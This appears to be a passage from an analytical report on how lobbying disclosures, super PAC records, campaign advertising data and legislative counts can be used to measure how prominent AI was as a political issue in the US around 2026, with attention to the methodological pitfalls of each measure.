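Federal law requires lobbyists and campaign groups to report much of what they spend, so their records include names, dates and dollar amounts that search data lack. Both lobbying and campaign finance records show a steep rise in activity on AI since 2023. They reflect how much organised interests and wealthy donors think they stand to gain or lose, which can be a great deal even when few voters think about the issue.

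### What a quarterly lobbying report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people who lobby the federal government for pay. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), someone is a lobbyist for a client if they contact officials for the client more than once and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A lobbying firm must register each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. A company or association with lobbyists on its own staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Both then file an LD-2 report within 20 days of the end of each quarter.

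Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is a useful example because the company, which develops the Claude models, lobbies on little except AI. It signed the form on July 20, the deadline.

A filer picks one or more general issue codes. The U.S. House of Representatives lists 79 of them, including codes for the beverage industry, sports and the gold standard, but none for AI. The nearest are "Computer Industry" and "Science/Technology". Anthropic used both, plus the codes for defense, health, consumer protection, energy and labor.

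Under each code, the filer describes the specific issues in its own words, and this free-text field is the only place where AI appears by name. Anthropic's descriptions contain 76 lines, but only 25 distinct ones, because the company repeated lines under different codes. Its lists for the computer industry and for science and technology are identical. Counting every line would therefore show about three times as much AI lobbying as Anthropic described. Two of the 25 distinct lines concern export controls and do not mention AI, so a keyword count would miss a chip company that filed only those two.

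The filer also names its lobbyists (Anthropic had seven) and the parts of government they contacted. The form gives only a single dollar figure for the whole quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic's was $1.97 million, a record for the company, according to Quartz (2026).

Filers do not divide that total by issue, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic spent on export controls and how much on child safety. Some trackers estimate the split, including Congress.wiki, which divides each filing's total evenly among the issues listed. That method would assign about $281,000 to each of Anthropic's seven issue codes, including health, where the company listed one line, and the computer industry, where it listed 25.

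### Why "spending on AI lobbying" is usually something else

Suppose a hospital chain spends $1 million a quarter on lobbying, nearly all of it about Medicare payments. One quarter its lobbyists also raise the use of AI in medical records, and the chain mentions this in its report. An analyst who totals the spending of every client that mentions AI will count the full $1 million as AI lobbying, although the chain may have spent only a few thousand dollars on it.

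Most published figures for AI lobbying are imprecise because analysts must either use a client's whole lobbying total or guess how much of it went to AI. The problem is worse for large companies. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology firm. Meta also runs social networks and an advertising business, so it has many issues besides AI to raise with Congress.

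Two Bloomberg Government figures show how unreliable totals for AI lobbying can be. *The Web of Tech Power* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) puts spending in 2025 at a record $130 million. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Government analysis that found more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent on a year earlier. Together, these figures imply spending of about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025 and an average of about $30 million in each of the other three. AI lobbying would then have fallen by more than a fifth during a year when other counts show it growing quickly. The two analyses more likely used different methods, in which case their figures are not comparable.

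Adding up reports can also count the same money twice, because a company with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same payments as income. Organisations may choose between accounting methods. Those that use tax-law definitions must include lobbying of state officials and appeals to the general public, while those that use the Act's definitions leave out the cost of placing advertisements that urge people to contact their representatives.

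The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, checks a sample of lobbying reports each year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), it reviewed 101 reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of all reports and their issue codes for 87 percent. This is reassuring about the income and expense totals, but GAO published no estimate for the free-text descriptions, on which every AI count depends. GAO also does not check for lobbyists who should have registered but did not.

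### How many clients lobby on AI

Counting clients avoids the problem with dollar figures. OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics, searched the filings for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) also searched for data centers, autonomous vehicles and a few related terms. Public Citizen wants Congress to regulate AI and presents the growth in AI lobbying as alarming, but anyone can repeat its searches in the public database.

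| Year | Organisations (OpenSecrets) | Clients (Public Citizen) | Share of all federal lobbyists who named AI issues (Public Citizen) | Lobbyists who named data centers (Public Citizen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 315 | 11% | 61 |
| 2021 | – | 283 | 10% | 57 |
| 2022 | about 158 | 304 | 11% | 68 |
| 2023 | 460 | 594 | 17% | 74 |
| 2024 | 648 | 821 | 24% | 153 |
| 2025 | – | 1,024 | 26% | 406 |

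The OpenSecrets figures for 2022 and 2023 come from ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, which gives the 2023 count and a rise of over 190 percent. The 2024 figure comes from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). ABC News also reported that the number "grew slightly" to 462 in 2024, presumably a count for part of the year. Comparing that count with the one for all of 2023 would have suggested that AI lobbying had levelled off, but the full-year count rose by 41 percent. Part-year counts for 2026 could mislead in the same way, and no full-year count is possible before fourth-quarter reports are due on January 20, 2027. Oprysko reports that more than 100 newcomers hired lobbyists for the first time in the first quarter.

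The choice of keywords affects both the count and its growth rate. Between 2022 and 2024, OpenSecrets' count quadrupled, while Public Citizen's grew by a factor of 2.7. Public Citizen's wider search probably included carmakers and others who were lobbying on self-driving vehicles long before ChatGPT, raising its starting count.

Keyword searches also miss some lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that an entity that reports lobbying on "energy infrastructure" may well mean data centers. Data center companies also argue for their interests in Federal Energy Regulatory Commission proceedings, work that does not appear in lobbying reports.

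Relabelling causes errors in the other direction. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes technology lobbyists who have rebranded themselves as AI lobbyists. If a bank's lobbyist wrote "automated fraud detection" in 2021 and "AI" in 2024 for the same work, the count would rise. New registrations are better evidence of growing interest than new words in old clients' reports, because a company has to pay to hire its first lobbyist.

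The 26 percent figure for 2025 is the share of federal lobbyists who named an AI issue at least once during the year, and most of them also worked on many other subjects. By this measure AI would have ranked fourth among all lobbying issues, behind the budget, taxes and health. But as Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge, the other issues are general codes that filers pick from a list, whereas any mention of AI in the text of a filing counts.

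Growth in client counts also slows as an issue matures. Public Citizen's count grew by 95 percent in 2023, 38 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025, partly because a company that already lobbies on AI is not counted again when it hires more lobbyists. To capture that hiring, Tanglis and O'Grady count each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. These pairs nearly quadrupled, from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, while the number of clients more than tripled.

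### Lobbying follows government and prefers quiet

In *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington*, Beth Leech and colleagues (2005) used reports filed under the same Act to study why some subjects attract more lobbying than others. They found that organisations lobby more where the government is already active, for example where Congress holds more hearings. A company has good reason to hire a lobbyist once a committee starts drafting rules for its industry.

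AI fits this account well. AI lobbying jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT's release had prompted hearings in Congress. Of the 25 distinct lines in Anthropic's report, 12 cite a numbered bill, and others cite the defense bill, the federal budget and a rule on chip exports. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a further spike in the third quarter of 2026, when both parties were criticizing the industry and regulation had become more likely.

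Some lobbying on AI is a response to AI bills, so a rise in both bills and lobbying reports is not two independent signs that AI matters more.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) explains why lobbying can grow while the public pays no attention. It studies corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan and finds that managers usually got the rules they wanted. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians had little to gain by opposing managers and relied on managers' expertise. When voters start paying attention, politicians have a reason to defy business, and its advantage shrinks. Companies with a lot at stake may therefore prefer to lobby heavily on an issue while it gets little public discussion.

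The number of clients lobbying on AI more than tripled from 2022 to 2025, and corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbyist–client pairs in 2025. Yet Gallup's technology category has not risen above 1 percent in any month since November 2025. The growth in lobbying is good evidence that companies in nearly every industry expected AI policy to affect them, but it is no evidence that voters expected it to affect them.

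Industry lobbying could still fail when the public paid little attention to AI. In July 2025, when hardly any voters named AI as a problem, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the limit on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. State officials and child-safety groups had organised against it.

### How federal campaign money becomes public

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects reports on money in federal elections, including periodic reports in which super PACs list their donors, spending and remaining cash. In an election year, many super PACs file in mid-April, mid-July and mid-October, and again before and after the general election, while others file monthly. They must also report spending for or against a candidate within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000 in a race. In the last 20 days before an election, they must report it within 24 hours once it reaches $1,000. These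 faster reports list the candidate and the amount but not the donors.

The public therefore learns within days what a group is spending but often waits weeks to learn who funded it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the super PAC network Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and had $34 million in cash. The cash figure came from a periodic report and was for an earlier date than the spending figure, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

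The delay matters most for groups that start raising money shortly before an election. For groups on the quarterly schedule, the last report before the November 2026 election was due on October 22 and covered money received up to October 14. A group that raised its first dollar on October 15 could advertise until election day and not name its donors until the next report, due on December 3.

Some donors never become public. A super PAC must name a nonprofit that gives it money, but the nonprofit usually does not have to name its own donors. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, the main pro-safety network, and announced the gift itself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections. Such a gift can still help a campaign indirectly if it covers bills the network would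 otherwise have paid with money it could spend on elections.

Outgoing money can be just as hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### What the AI groups raised and spent

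Two networks dominated AI spending on the 2026 congressional elections, and each had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table combines figures from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

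| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna; the investor Joe Lonsdale | Anthropic ($20 million by March); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Money raised | Over $140 million by April, by the network's own account | At least the amounts above |
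| Election spending by late June, including allied groups | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores in New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The pro-safety side outspent the industry side in the primaries, although Leading the Future had raised far more. Press coverage of "AI industry money" can give the impression that the industry side spent more.

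Leading the Future's $140 million figure should be treated with caution because it comes from the network's own announcement. Stan reports that the network finished the campaign with just over $20 million, and that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Even if Leading the Future had spent all $79 million, more than $40 million of the announced total would be unaccounted for. Some may have gone to staff, polling or advertising that did not concern candidates, and the total may have included unpaid pledges. The receipts in FEC reports are a better source for forecasters who want to count only money received.

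The table omits Meta's super PACs because the company set them up mainly to influence state elections, and the $79 million covers only congressional races. State agencies, each with its own rules, collect many of the reports on that spending. An analyst who wants a total for AI money in politics would have to add the state records one by one.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million (42 percent) of it on the race involving Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Stan's figures for the race add up to about $23 million. A monthly chart of AI spending would show a spike around the June primary, much of it from this one contest between two sets of donors. According to Fortune, it was the only race up to that point in which both sides of the AI debate had fought each other.

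According to Bot Mutiny, Bores believes that this money drew more attention to AI as an issue. He had just lost, so he had an interest in that explanation, but it points to a problem with using campaign money to measure an issue's prominence. The spending may itself make the issue more prominent, at least in one district for a few weeks. It doesn't always, because an AI group's advertisement may not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only in connection with defeating China.

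After June the industry's network became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Critics quoted by Sledge attribute the retreat to public anger over data centers and jobs. If they are right, lower industry spending in contested races was a sign that AI had become more prominent with voters. Another explanation is that primaries in safe seats decide who goes to Congress and cost outside groups much less to influence than contested general elections, so a network seeking allies in Congress would have spent heavily on them anyway.

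### Win rates

Groups often announce the share of their candidates who won. The best-documented example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose approach the AI groups copied. After the election, its spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined the races and found that this figure depended almost entirely on which ones Fairshake had entered.

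| Way of measuring Fairshake's success in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| All races, by its own count | 86 of 93 (92%) |
| Races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 (100%) |
| Competitive races | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Share of its $154.5 million that backed winners | About half |

White is a long-standing critic of the cryptocurrency industry, and deciding which races were competitive involves some judgement, but the result does not depend much on exactly which races are counted. A group can raise its win rate as high as it likes by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, which costs little compared with a contested Senate race.

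The same caution applies to the AI groups. In the first primaries, in March, Leading the Future spent between $500,000 and $750,000 on each of three Republicans in Texas and North Carolina, and all three came first. One of them had President Trump's endorsement, which probably helped more than the advertising. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest general election races lost. The biggest loss was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". These losses are also hard to attribute to AI, because there was a national swing to the Democrats.

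Even a clear election result can be hard to score as a win or loss for donors. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost, so the race counts as a win for the network. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and shared much of the agenda of Public First, which spent about $15 million on the losing side. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections, but a win rate can't show whether the spending worked overall, because the donors also wanted to discourage members of Congress from opposing them.

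### The cryptocurrency comparison

The cryptocurrency industry has spent heavily on elections, though few voters consider cryptocurrency their top concern. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections and claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who had been sceptical of the industry, lost his seat. White calculates that cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $170 million in 2026. In a poll that year for the news site CoinDesk, 1 percent of voters named cryptocurrency as their top concern.

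Super PAC spending lacks discriminant validity as a measure of public salience because it depends strongly on the wealth and determination of a few donors. The cryptocurrency industry spent about $170 million and the AI groups $79 million, but polls do not suggest that cryptocurrency was about twice as prominent as AI in 2026. On closed lists, 1 to 2 percent of respondents chose AI as the single top issue, which put it level with cryptocurrency or slightly ahead. Dozens of towns also voted on data centers.

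The amounts also depend heavily on a few large donors. Andreessen and Horowitz alone gave Leading the Future $50 million, more than a third of the total it had announced by April. If they had given nothing, the recorded total for AI would have been much smaller, even with the views of voters, candidates and lawmakers unchanged. The number of separate donors, or of companies giving for the first time, would be harder for one person to change.

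This kind of spending can still be a good guide to what Congress takes seriously. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of being targeted next. Lawmakers can have this fear even if voters don't care about cryptocurrency, because the advertisements can attack a candidate over anything, but it depends on the groups looking strong. In Ohio, the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. If White is right that this has weakened the groups, lawmakers may pay less attention to cryptocurrency donors in the next Congress even if polls on cryptocurrency do not change.

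## What campaign advertisements say

Campaign finance records show who paid for an advertisement but not what it was about. Finding that out requires watching the advertisement or searching its text, and different methods give very different results. By one count, Republicans spent slightly more than Democrats on advertisements about data centers in 2026, but by another they spent a fifth as much as Democrats.

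### How firms track and code advertisements

Most published figures are based on data from AdImpact, a commercial firm that monitors television advertising in all 210 US media markets and has cataloged more than 1.8 million different advertisements, according to The Cook Political Report's *Tracking Issue Trends, Weekly* (2026). The firm logs each airing and estimates its cost, which depends partly on who is buying. In the 60 days before a general election, federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rate, while super PACs pay whatever the station charges, so a candidate gets more airtime than a super PAC for the same money.

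AdImpact's staff then review each advertisement and give it up to three tags from a list of 78 issues, according to the company's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026). If a commercial covers prices, healthcare, taxes and data centers, at least one of them gets no tag.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, uses AdImpact's recordings but codes the issues itself. It reports the percentage of airings that mention each issue, and one airing can count toward several. People watched the advertisements to produce the summer figures. For some autumn figures on House races, a computer classified only the audio, so it could not detect company logos or on-screen text. The project warned that these estimates might change after visual and human analysis.

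Its issue figures for the summer also cover only local broadcast television. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) shows that broadcast took 46 percent of the money spent on advertisements in House, Senate and governor's races up to August 9. Streaming and other internet-connected television took 26 percent, digital platforms 14 percent and local cable 12 percent.

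Researchers can find digital advertisements in the public libraries of political advertising that Meta and Google maintain. *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against the big technology companies, notes that Google's library has no keyword search. Researchers must look up one advertiser at a time, and will miss any group they have not heard of. Tech Oversight concentrated on candidates and on prominent groups such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly support Democrats, so its digital search probably found Democratic advertisements more easily than Republican ones.

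### Unique advertisements, airings and dollars

An analyst can count different advertisements, the number of times they aired, or the money spent on them. The invented figures below show how each measure can rank a different issue first.

| Issue | Unique advertisements | Airings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 40 | 6,000 | $3 million |
| Taxes | 15 | 20,000 | $5 million |
| Immigration | 10 | 10,000 | $12 million |

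Data centers have the most unique advertisements because many candidates each made one and ran it briefly. Taxes have the most airings because those commercials ran in small markets where airtime is cheap. Immigration has the highest spending because a few groups bought expensive slots in big cities. The number of unique advertisements best indicates how many campaigns think a subject is worth raising, airings are closer to what viewers saw, and dollars reflect how much sponsors were willing to spend.

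Counting advertisements can give a different result from adding up spending. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) carries an NPR analysis of AdImpact data for January to August. Democrats ran 127 advertisements that mentioned data centers and Republicans ran 67, but spending was almost equal, at over $21 million for Democratic candidates and over $22 million for Republican ones. Republicans spent about twice as much per advertisement on average.

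### Counts of data center advertisements in 2026

*Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) gives the latest total, using AdImpact's figures for the general election. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a digital advertisement count from the Absecon Group, a political strategy firm.

| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Total | Democrats and Republicans |
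|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdImpact | To late August | Broadcast advertisements tagged "data centers" | $7.6 million, over 15,000 airings | 73% and 26% of the money |
| MPR News | January–August | Advertisements for governor, House and Senate that mention data centers | Over $45 million | Over $21 million and over $22 million |
| Greenwood | To September | Campaigns at every level with Meta or Google advertisements that mention data centers | 717 campaigns, $3.26 million | 342 and 236 campaigns |
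| Otterbein and Thompson | General election, to late October | Advertisements about data centers | $173 million | $140 million and $28 million |
| Tech Oversight | July 1–October 30 | Federal and governors' races with at least one advertisement on "tech accountability" | 136 races | 125 and 28 races |

The first two rows use the same firm's data for nearly the same months, yet one total is six times the other. AdImpact's own figure covers only broadcast television. If broadcast took 46 percent of the money, as it did for political advertising generally, the total for all media would be about $17 million, which still leaves most of the gap. The rest is probably because the larger total counts advertisements that mention data centers, while AdImpact's counts only those tagged as being about them. A PAC supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, paid over $2.5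 million to air an advertisement in which he vowed to protect families from data centers. That is more than the top advertiser on AdImpact's data center list had spent, but the PAC is not on the list, presumably because reviewers tagged the advertisement with other issues.

The even split between the parties in NPR's analysis is due in large part to the Republican primary for governor of Georgia. The governor's race accounted for $12.8 million, spent on nine advertisements. Six of them opposed Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, and cited data centers to support claims that he was corrupt. More than half of all Republican spending on the subject was in Georgia. After the primaries, Democrats outspent Republicans five to one.

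Much of the 23-fold rise from $7.6 million in August to $173 million in October comes from a change in what was counted. NPR's monthly figures are a safer guide to growth because they follow one rule throughout. They rise from a handful of mentions in January to 62 in June, over 110 in July and about 164 in August.

Greenwood's party figures and the 58 independent, third-party and nonpartisan campaigns add up to 636, not 717. That is also the number of campaigns that criticised data centers or wanted more regulation of them, so the party split probably describes only the critics. Only 10 campaigns defended data centers. Most of the 717 campaigns spent less than $500, so the count is good evidence that the subject had spread to county commission and city council races, but weak evidence that many voters saw the advertisements.

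Until August, data centers were mainly a subject in governors' races. NPR found about $32 million in ad spending in those races, $8 million in House races and $5.3 million in Senate races. This makes sense because states have far more control than Congress over where companies build. In the general election, about $95 million of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and over $11 million went to Texas. One state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs drew more than $4 million.

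### How data centers compared with the leading issues

In the Wesleyan figures up to August 2, the cost of living appeared in 36 percent of Democratic airings in House races, and immigration appeared in 40 percent of Republican ones. In Senate races, the most common issue was policing for Democrats, at 31 percent, and immigration for Republicans, at 38 percent. The project published the top 15 issues for each party in each chamber, and neither AI nor data centers is on any of the four lists. Some data center advertisements may have been counted under other issues, such as "energy policy," which appeared in 14 percent of Democratic House airings, or "business," which appeared in 25 percent.

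AdImpact ranked data centers 43rd of its 78 issues in late August, with 0.25 percent of issue-tagged spending. That percentage implies total issue-tagged spending of about $3 billion, more than twice what the Wesleyan project recorded for all broadcast advertising in House, Senate and governors' races up to August 9. AdImpact's total covers more offices and a few more weeks, but AdImpact probably also counts an advertisement's full cost under each of its tags. If so, data centers featured in more than 0.25 percent of the advertising. The rank is also an unreliable guide to public concern, since data centers ranked next to foreign policy in a year when the United States was at war with Iran.

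By the end of October the share was clearly higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts all spending for the cycle at over $7 billion, which would make the $173 million about 2.5 percent. Around $4 billion of that spending came after early August, and the $173 million is about 4 percent of this smaller sum. Both percentages are rough because the two totals may not cover the same offices, but they are still far below the figures for the leading issues. The project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026) lists the cost of living and taxes as the top subjects in congressional advertisements in September. Its *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026* (2026) reports that ethics appeared in 30 percent of pro-Democratic Senate airings from September 7 to October 11.

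Some voters saw more of these advertisements than the national shares suggest. Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center advertisements in Ohio. The Wesleyan figures imply that the Democratic side spent about $117 million on the Ohio Senate race between September 8 and October 25, so advertisements featuring data centers may have made up as much as a quarter of Democratic spending on that race. The true share was lower if some of the $28 million went to other Ohio races or was spent before September.

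### What an "AI ad" can mean

None of these counts shows how many advertisements mention AI. Tech Oversight searched television captions for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". AI is not among the terms it lists, so the search could miss a commercial about AI and jobs but include one about online safety that was unrelated to AI.

Some advertisements were about AI policy itself. In February, Public First Action, which Anthropic helped fund, warned viewers in northern New Jersey that Congress could leave them vulnerable to harm from AI, according to a New York Times report quoted by Currier (2026). Tech Oversight found candidates who warned of AI's dangers or linked it to denials of health coverage, but says the most common theme was tying big technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to a corrupt Washington.

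Many data center advertisements are about electricity bills. One in Texas opens with someone asking a chatbot why their electric bill is going up (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Candidates combined affordability, data centers and electricity rates into a single story, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. A voter who responds to that story may care about the bill and have no view on AI. But Miquel Vila, an analyst at the research project Data Center Watch, argues in Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) that people far from any site oppose data centers because they see them as the embodiment of AI. Both kinds of voter exist, and spending totals cannot distinguish between them.

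Other advertisements attack an opponent's integrity by pointing to support from the technology industry. In North Carolina's 1st District, one criticised the Republican Laurie Buckhout for receiving support from an AI super PAC, and in Texas the Democrat James Talarico attacked his opponent's donations from the industry. These advertisements belong with the record level of advertising on government ethics, because their sponsors would probably have made the same commercials about oil or drug companies if those had been the donors.

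Advertisements made *with* AI are a separate category from advertisements about AI, though news reports often call both "AI ads". Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 advertisements made with AI by September 4, with just under $80 million in spending. These are usually about subjects other than AI. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes one in which a fake Talarico sings in a dress. Republican sponsors accounted for 83 percent of spending on advertisements made with AI, while Democrats accounted for 81 percent of general election spending on data center advertisements, so merging the two categories would hide a large partisan difference in each.

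The $80 million measures something different from the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races. The $80 million is also an undercount, because 69 percent of the advertisements carried no disclaimer and the researchers had to find those through news reports or by eye. The categories can overlap. The climate news site Heatmap found that many of the industry's advertisements praising data centers appeared to be AI-generated and had no label.

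### Why a party may stay silent

Candidates tend to talk about issues where they have an advantage, so one party's silence on an issue is poor evidence that voters don't care about it. Michigan Public's *Republican campaigns see immigration as a winning issue for midterms* (2026) reports that Republicans spent more than Democrats on immigration advertisements in the first half of 2026, while Democrats spent more on healthcare advertisements.

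Republicans in the Ohio Senate race spent nothing on advertisements about data centers, although their senator, Jon Husted, was by far the biggest target of such advertisements in the country. In an internal memo, the National Republican Senatorial Committee called data centers a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" and warned the technology industry about the consequences of a Husted defeat. An analyst who counted only Republican advertisements in Ohio would have missed the party's concern about the issue.

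When neither party advertises on a subject, voters may not care about it, or the parties may offer the same thing. The second explanation could apply to AI regulation, since half of Americans told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI. Parties can also advertise less on a subject because their strategy has changed. Abortion appeared in only 15 percent of Democratic House airings up to August, much less often than in the previous two election cycles, but voters had not necessarily stopped caring about it.

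### Advertisements from groups that the AI industry funds

The groups with the strongest interest in AI policy mostly advertised on other subjects. Leading the Future and Public First both largely avoided advertisements that mention AI, according to News Times' *‘I got crushed’* (2026), a reposted article from June. The "MAGA warrior" commercial in Texas described earlier is typical. The main exception was the Manhattan primary in which the two networks fought over Alex Bores. A donor who wants a friendly member of Congress has no reason to pay for a message about AI if one about immigration or Trump wins more votes.

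Neither AdImpact's snapshot nor the Wesleyan tables sort advertisements by who funded the sponsor, so they cannot show exactly how many AI super PAC advertisements mentioned AI. A researcher could calculate this by matching each group's FEC spending reports to commercials in AdImpact's catalog, then searching the transcripts and images. Without that step, AI super PAC spending should not be included in a total for advertising about AI. For example, the Wesleyan project records $2.5 million from Public First Action in support of Donalds, but that amount does not show whether the advertisements mentioned technology.

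The industry paid for advertisements about data centers, mostly outside candidates' campaigns. Meta spent more than $6 million on them in eight states and Washington, D.C., in late 2025. OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026) traces similar campaigns to the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Microsoft, Google and Meta. In August, Build American AI, a group tied to Leading the Future, announced a campaign to defend data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Sludge's *AI money floods state fights over data centers* (2026) reports that the group told Axios it had $50 million in the bank.

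AdImpact told Otterbein and Thompson that it could not identify any commercial making an overtly positive case for data centers, but its own August snapshot describes one, from the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) also reports at least $2.54 million in television advertising by a pro-data-center group in Ohio. AdImpact may have searched only advertisements about candidates. If so, the $173 million would leave out much of the industry's advertising, and that advertising is itself a sign that companies thought the public was paying attention.

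### Whether advertising follows or shapes voters' priorities

Tech Oversight argues that campaigns follow voters, because they poll and test a message before spending heavily on it, so advertisements in more than 130 races are strong evidence of public feeling. Campaigns do test messages, but candidates in the same party share pollsters, consultants and advice from national committees, and they copy advertisements that seem to work, so their decisions were not independent. Message tests like Blue Rose's also reveal little about how much voters already cared about AI.

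The timing better supports the idea that advertising followed opinion. In the Politico polls, opposition to nearby data centers rose sharply between January and July, especially among Harris voters. AdImpact found only 42 broadcast advertisements about data centers from January through June, compared with 55 in July and August alone. Most people who turned against data centers between January and July had probably not seen a campaign commercial about them.

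However, advertisers' priorities do not fully match the public's. Daniller and colleagues found that among registered voters who answered Pew's open question in July, 9 percent named government ethics and reform, which ranked second to the economy and ahead of immigration, and 4 percent named Trump. Democratic advertising fits that list fairly well, but Republicans made immigration their leading subject in both chambers, and Trump appeared in 57 percent of all federal airings up to August. This is partly because many of those advertisements were aimed at primary voters, whose priorities differ from everyone else's.

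Advertising could also change what people tell pollsters. Johns found that some voters in Britain name whatever issue a campaign has made prominent. If American voters did the same in 2026, the $173 million would have raised the number who mentioned data centers in October polls without making the issue matter more to their vote.

Researchers could use television markets that cross state lines to test whether advertisements change which problems people name. Stations in Cincinnati also reach northern Kentucky, where people saw advertisements for an Ohio Senate race in which they could not vote. Researchers could ask people there, and in Kentucky counties served by other stations, to name the most important problem in their own words. If the two areas gave similar answers before the autumn campaign but more people in northern Kentucky named data centers after it, the advertisements would be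 the most likely cause. Researchers would need to exclude counties with their own data center projects, because a local dispute could produce the same result.

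## Bills, hearings, speeches and laws

Lawmakers produce public documents all year, whereas candidates advertise for only a few months before an election. Analysts measure how much attention legislators give AI by counting the bills, hearings, speeches, votes and laws that concern it. The totals depend heavily on who is counting. For 2025, published counts of AI bills in state legislatures range from 210 to more than 1,200.

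### What adds one to each count

| Count | What it takes to add one | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | One member submits a text | Duplicates, reintroduced bills, passing mentions |
| Hearings | A committee chair gives the subject a place on a crowded calendar | The majority party chooses the subjects |
| Floor speeches | One member speaks, or submits written remarks for the record | Passing mentions, a few very talkative members |
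| Recorded votes | Every member present takes a public position | Votes on large bills, which reveal little about any one clause |
| Laws | Both chambers pass a text, and usually a governor or president signs it | Minor laws count as much as major ones |

The number of bills is the most popular measure of AI's prominence in legislatures and the easiest to inflate. By January 13, 2026, lawmakers in 19 states had filed more than 150 AI bills for the new year's sessions, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026). Missouri had 26 of them, among the most of any state and nearly twice as many as Florida. Yet Missouri enacted no AI laws between 2016 and 2025, tying it with Rhode Island for last place, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

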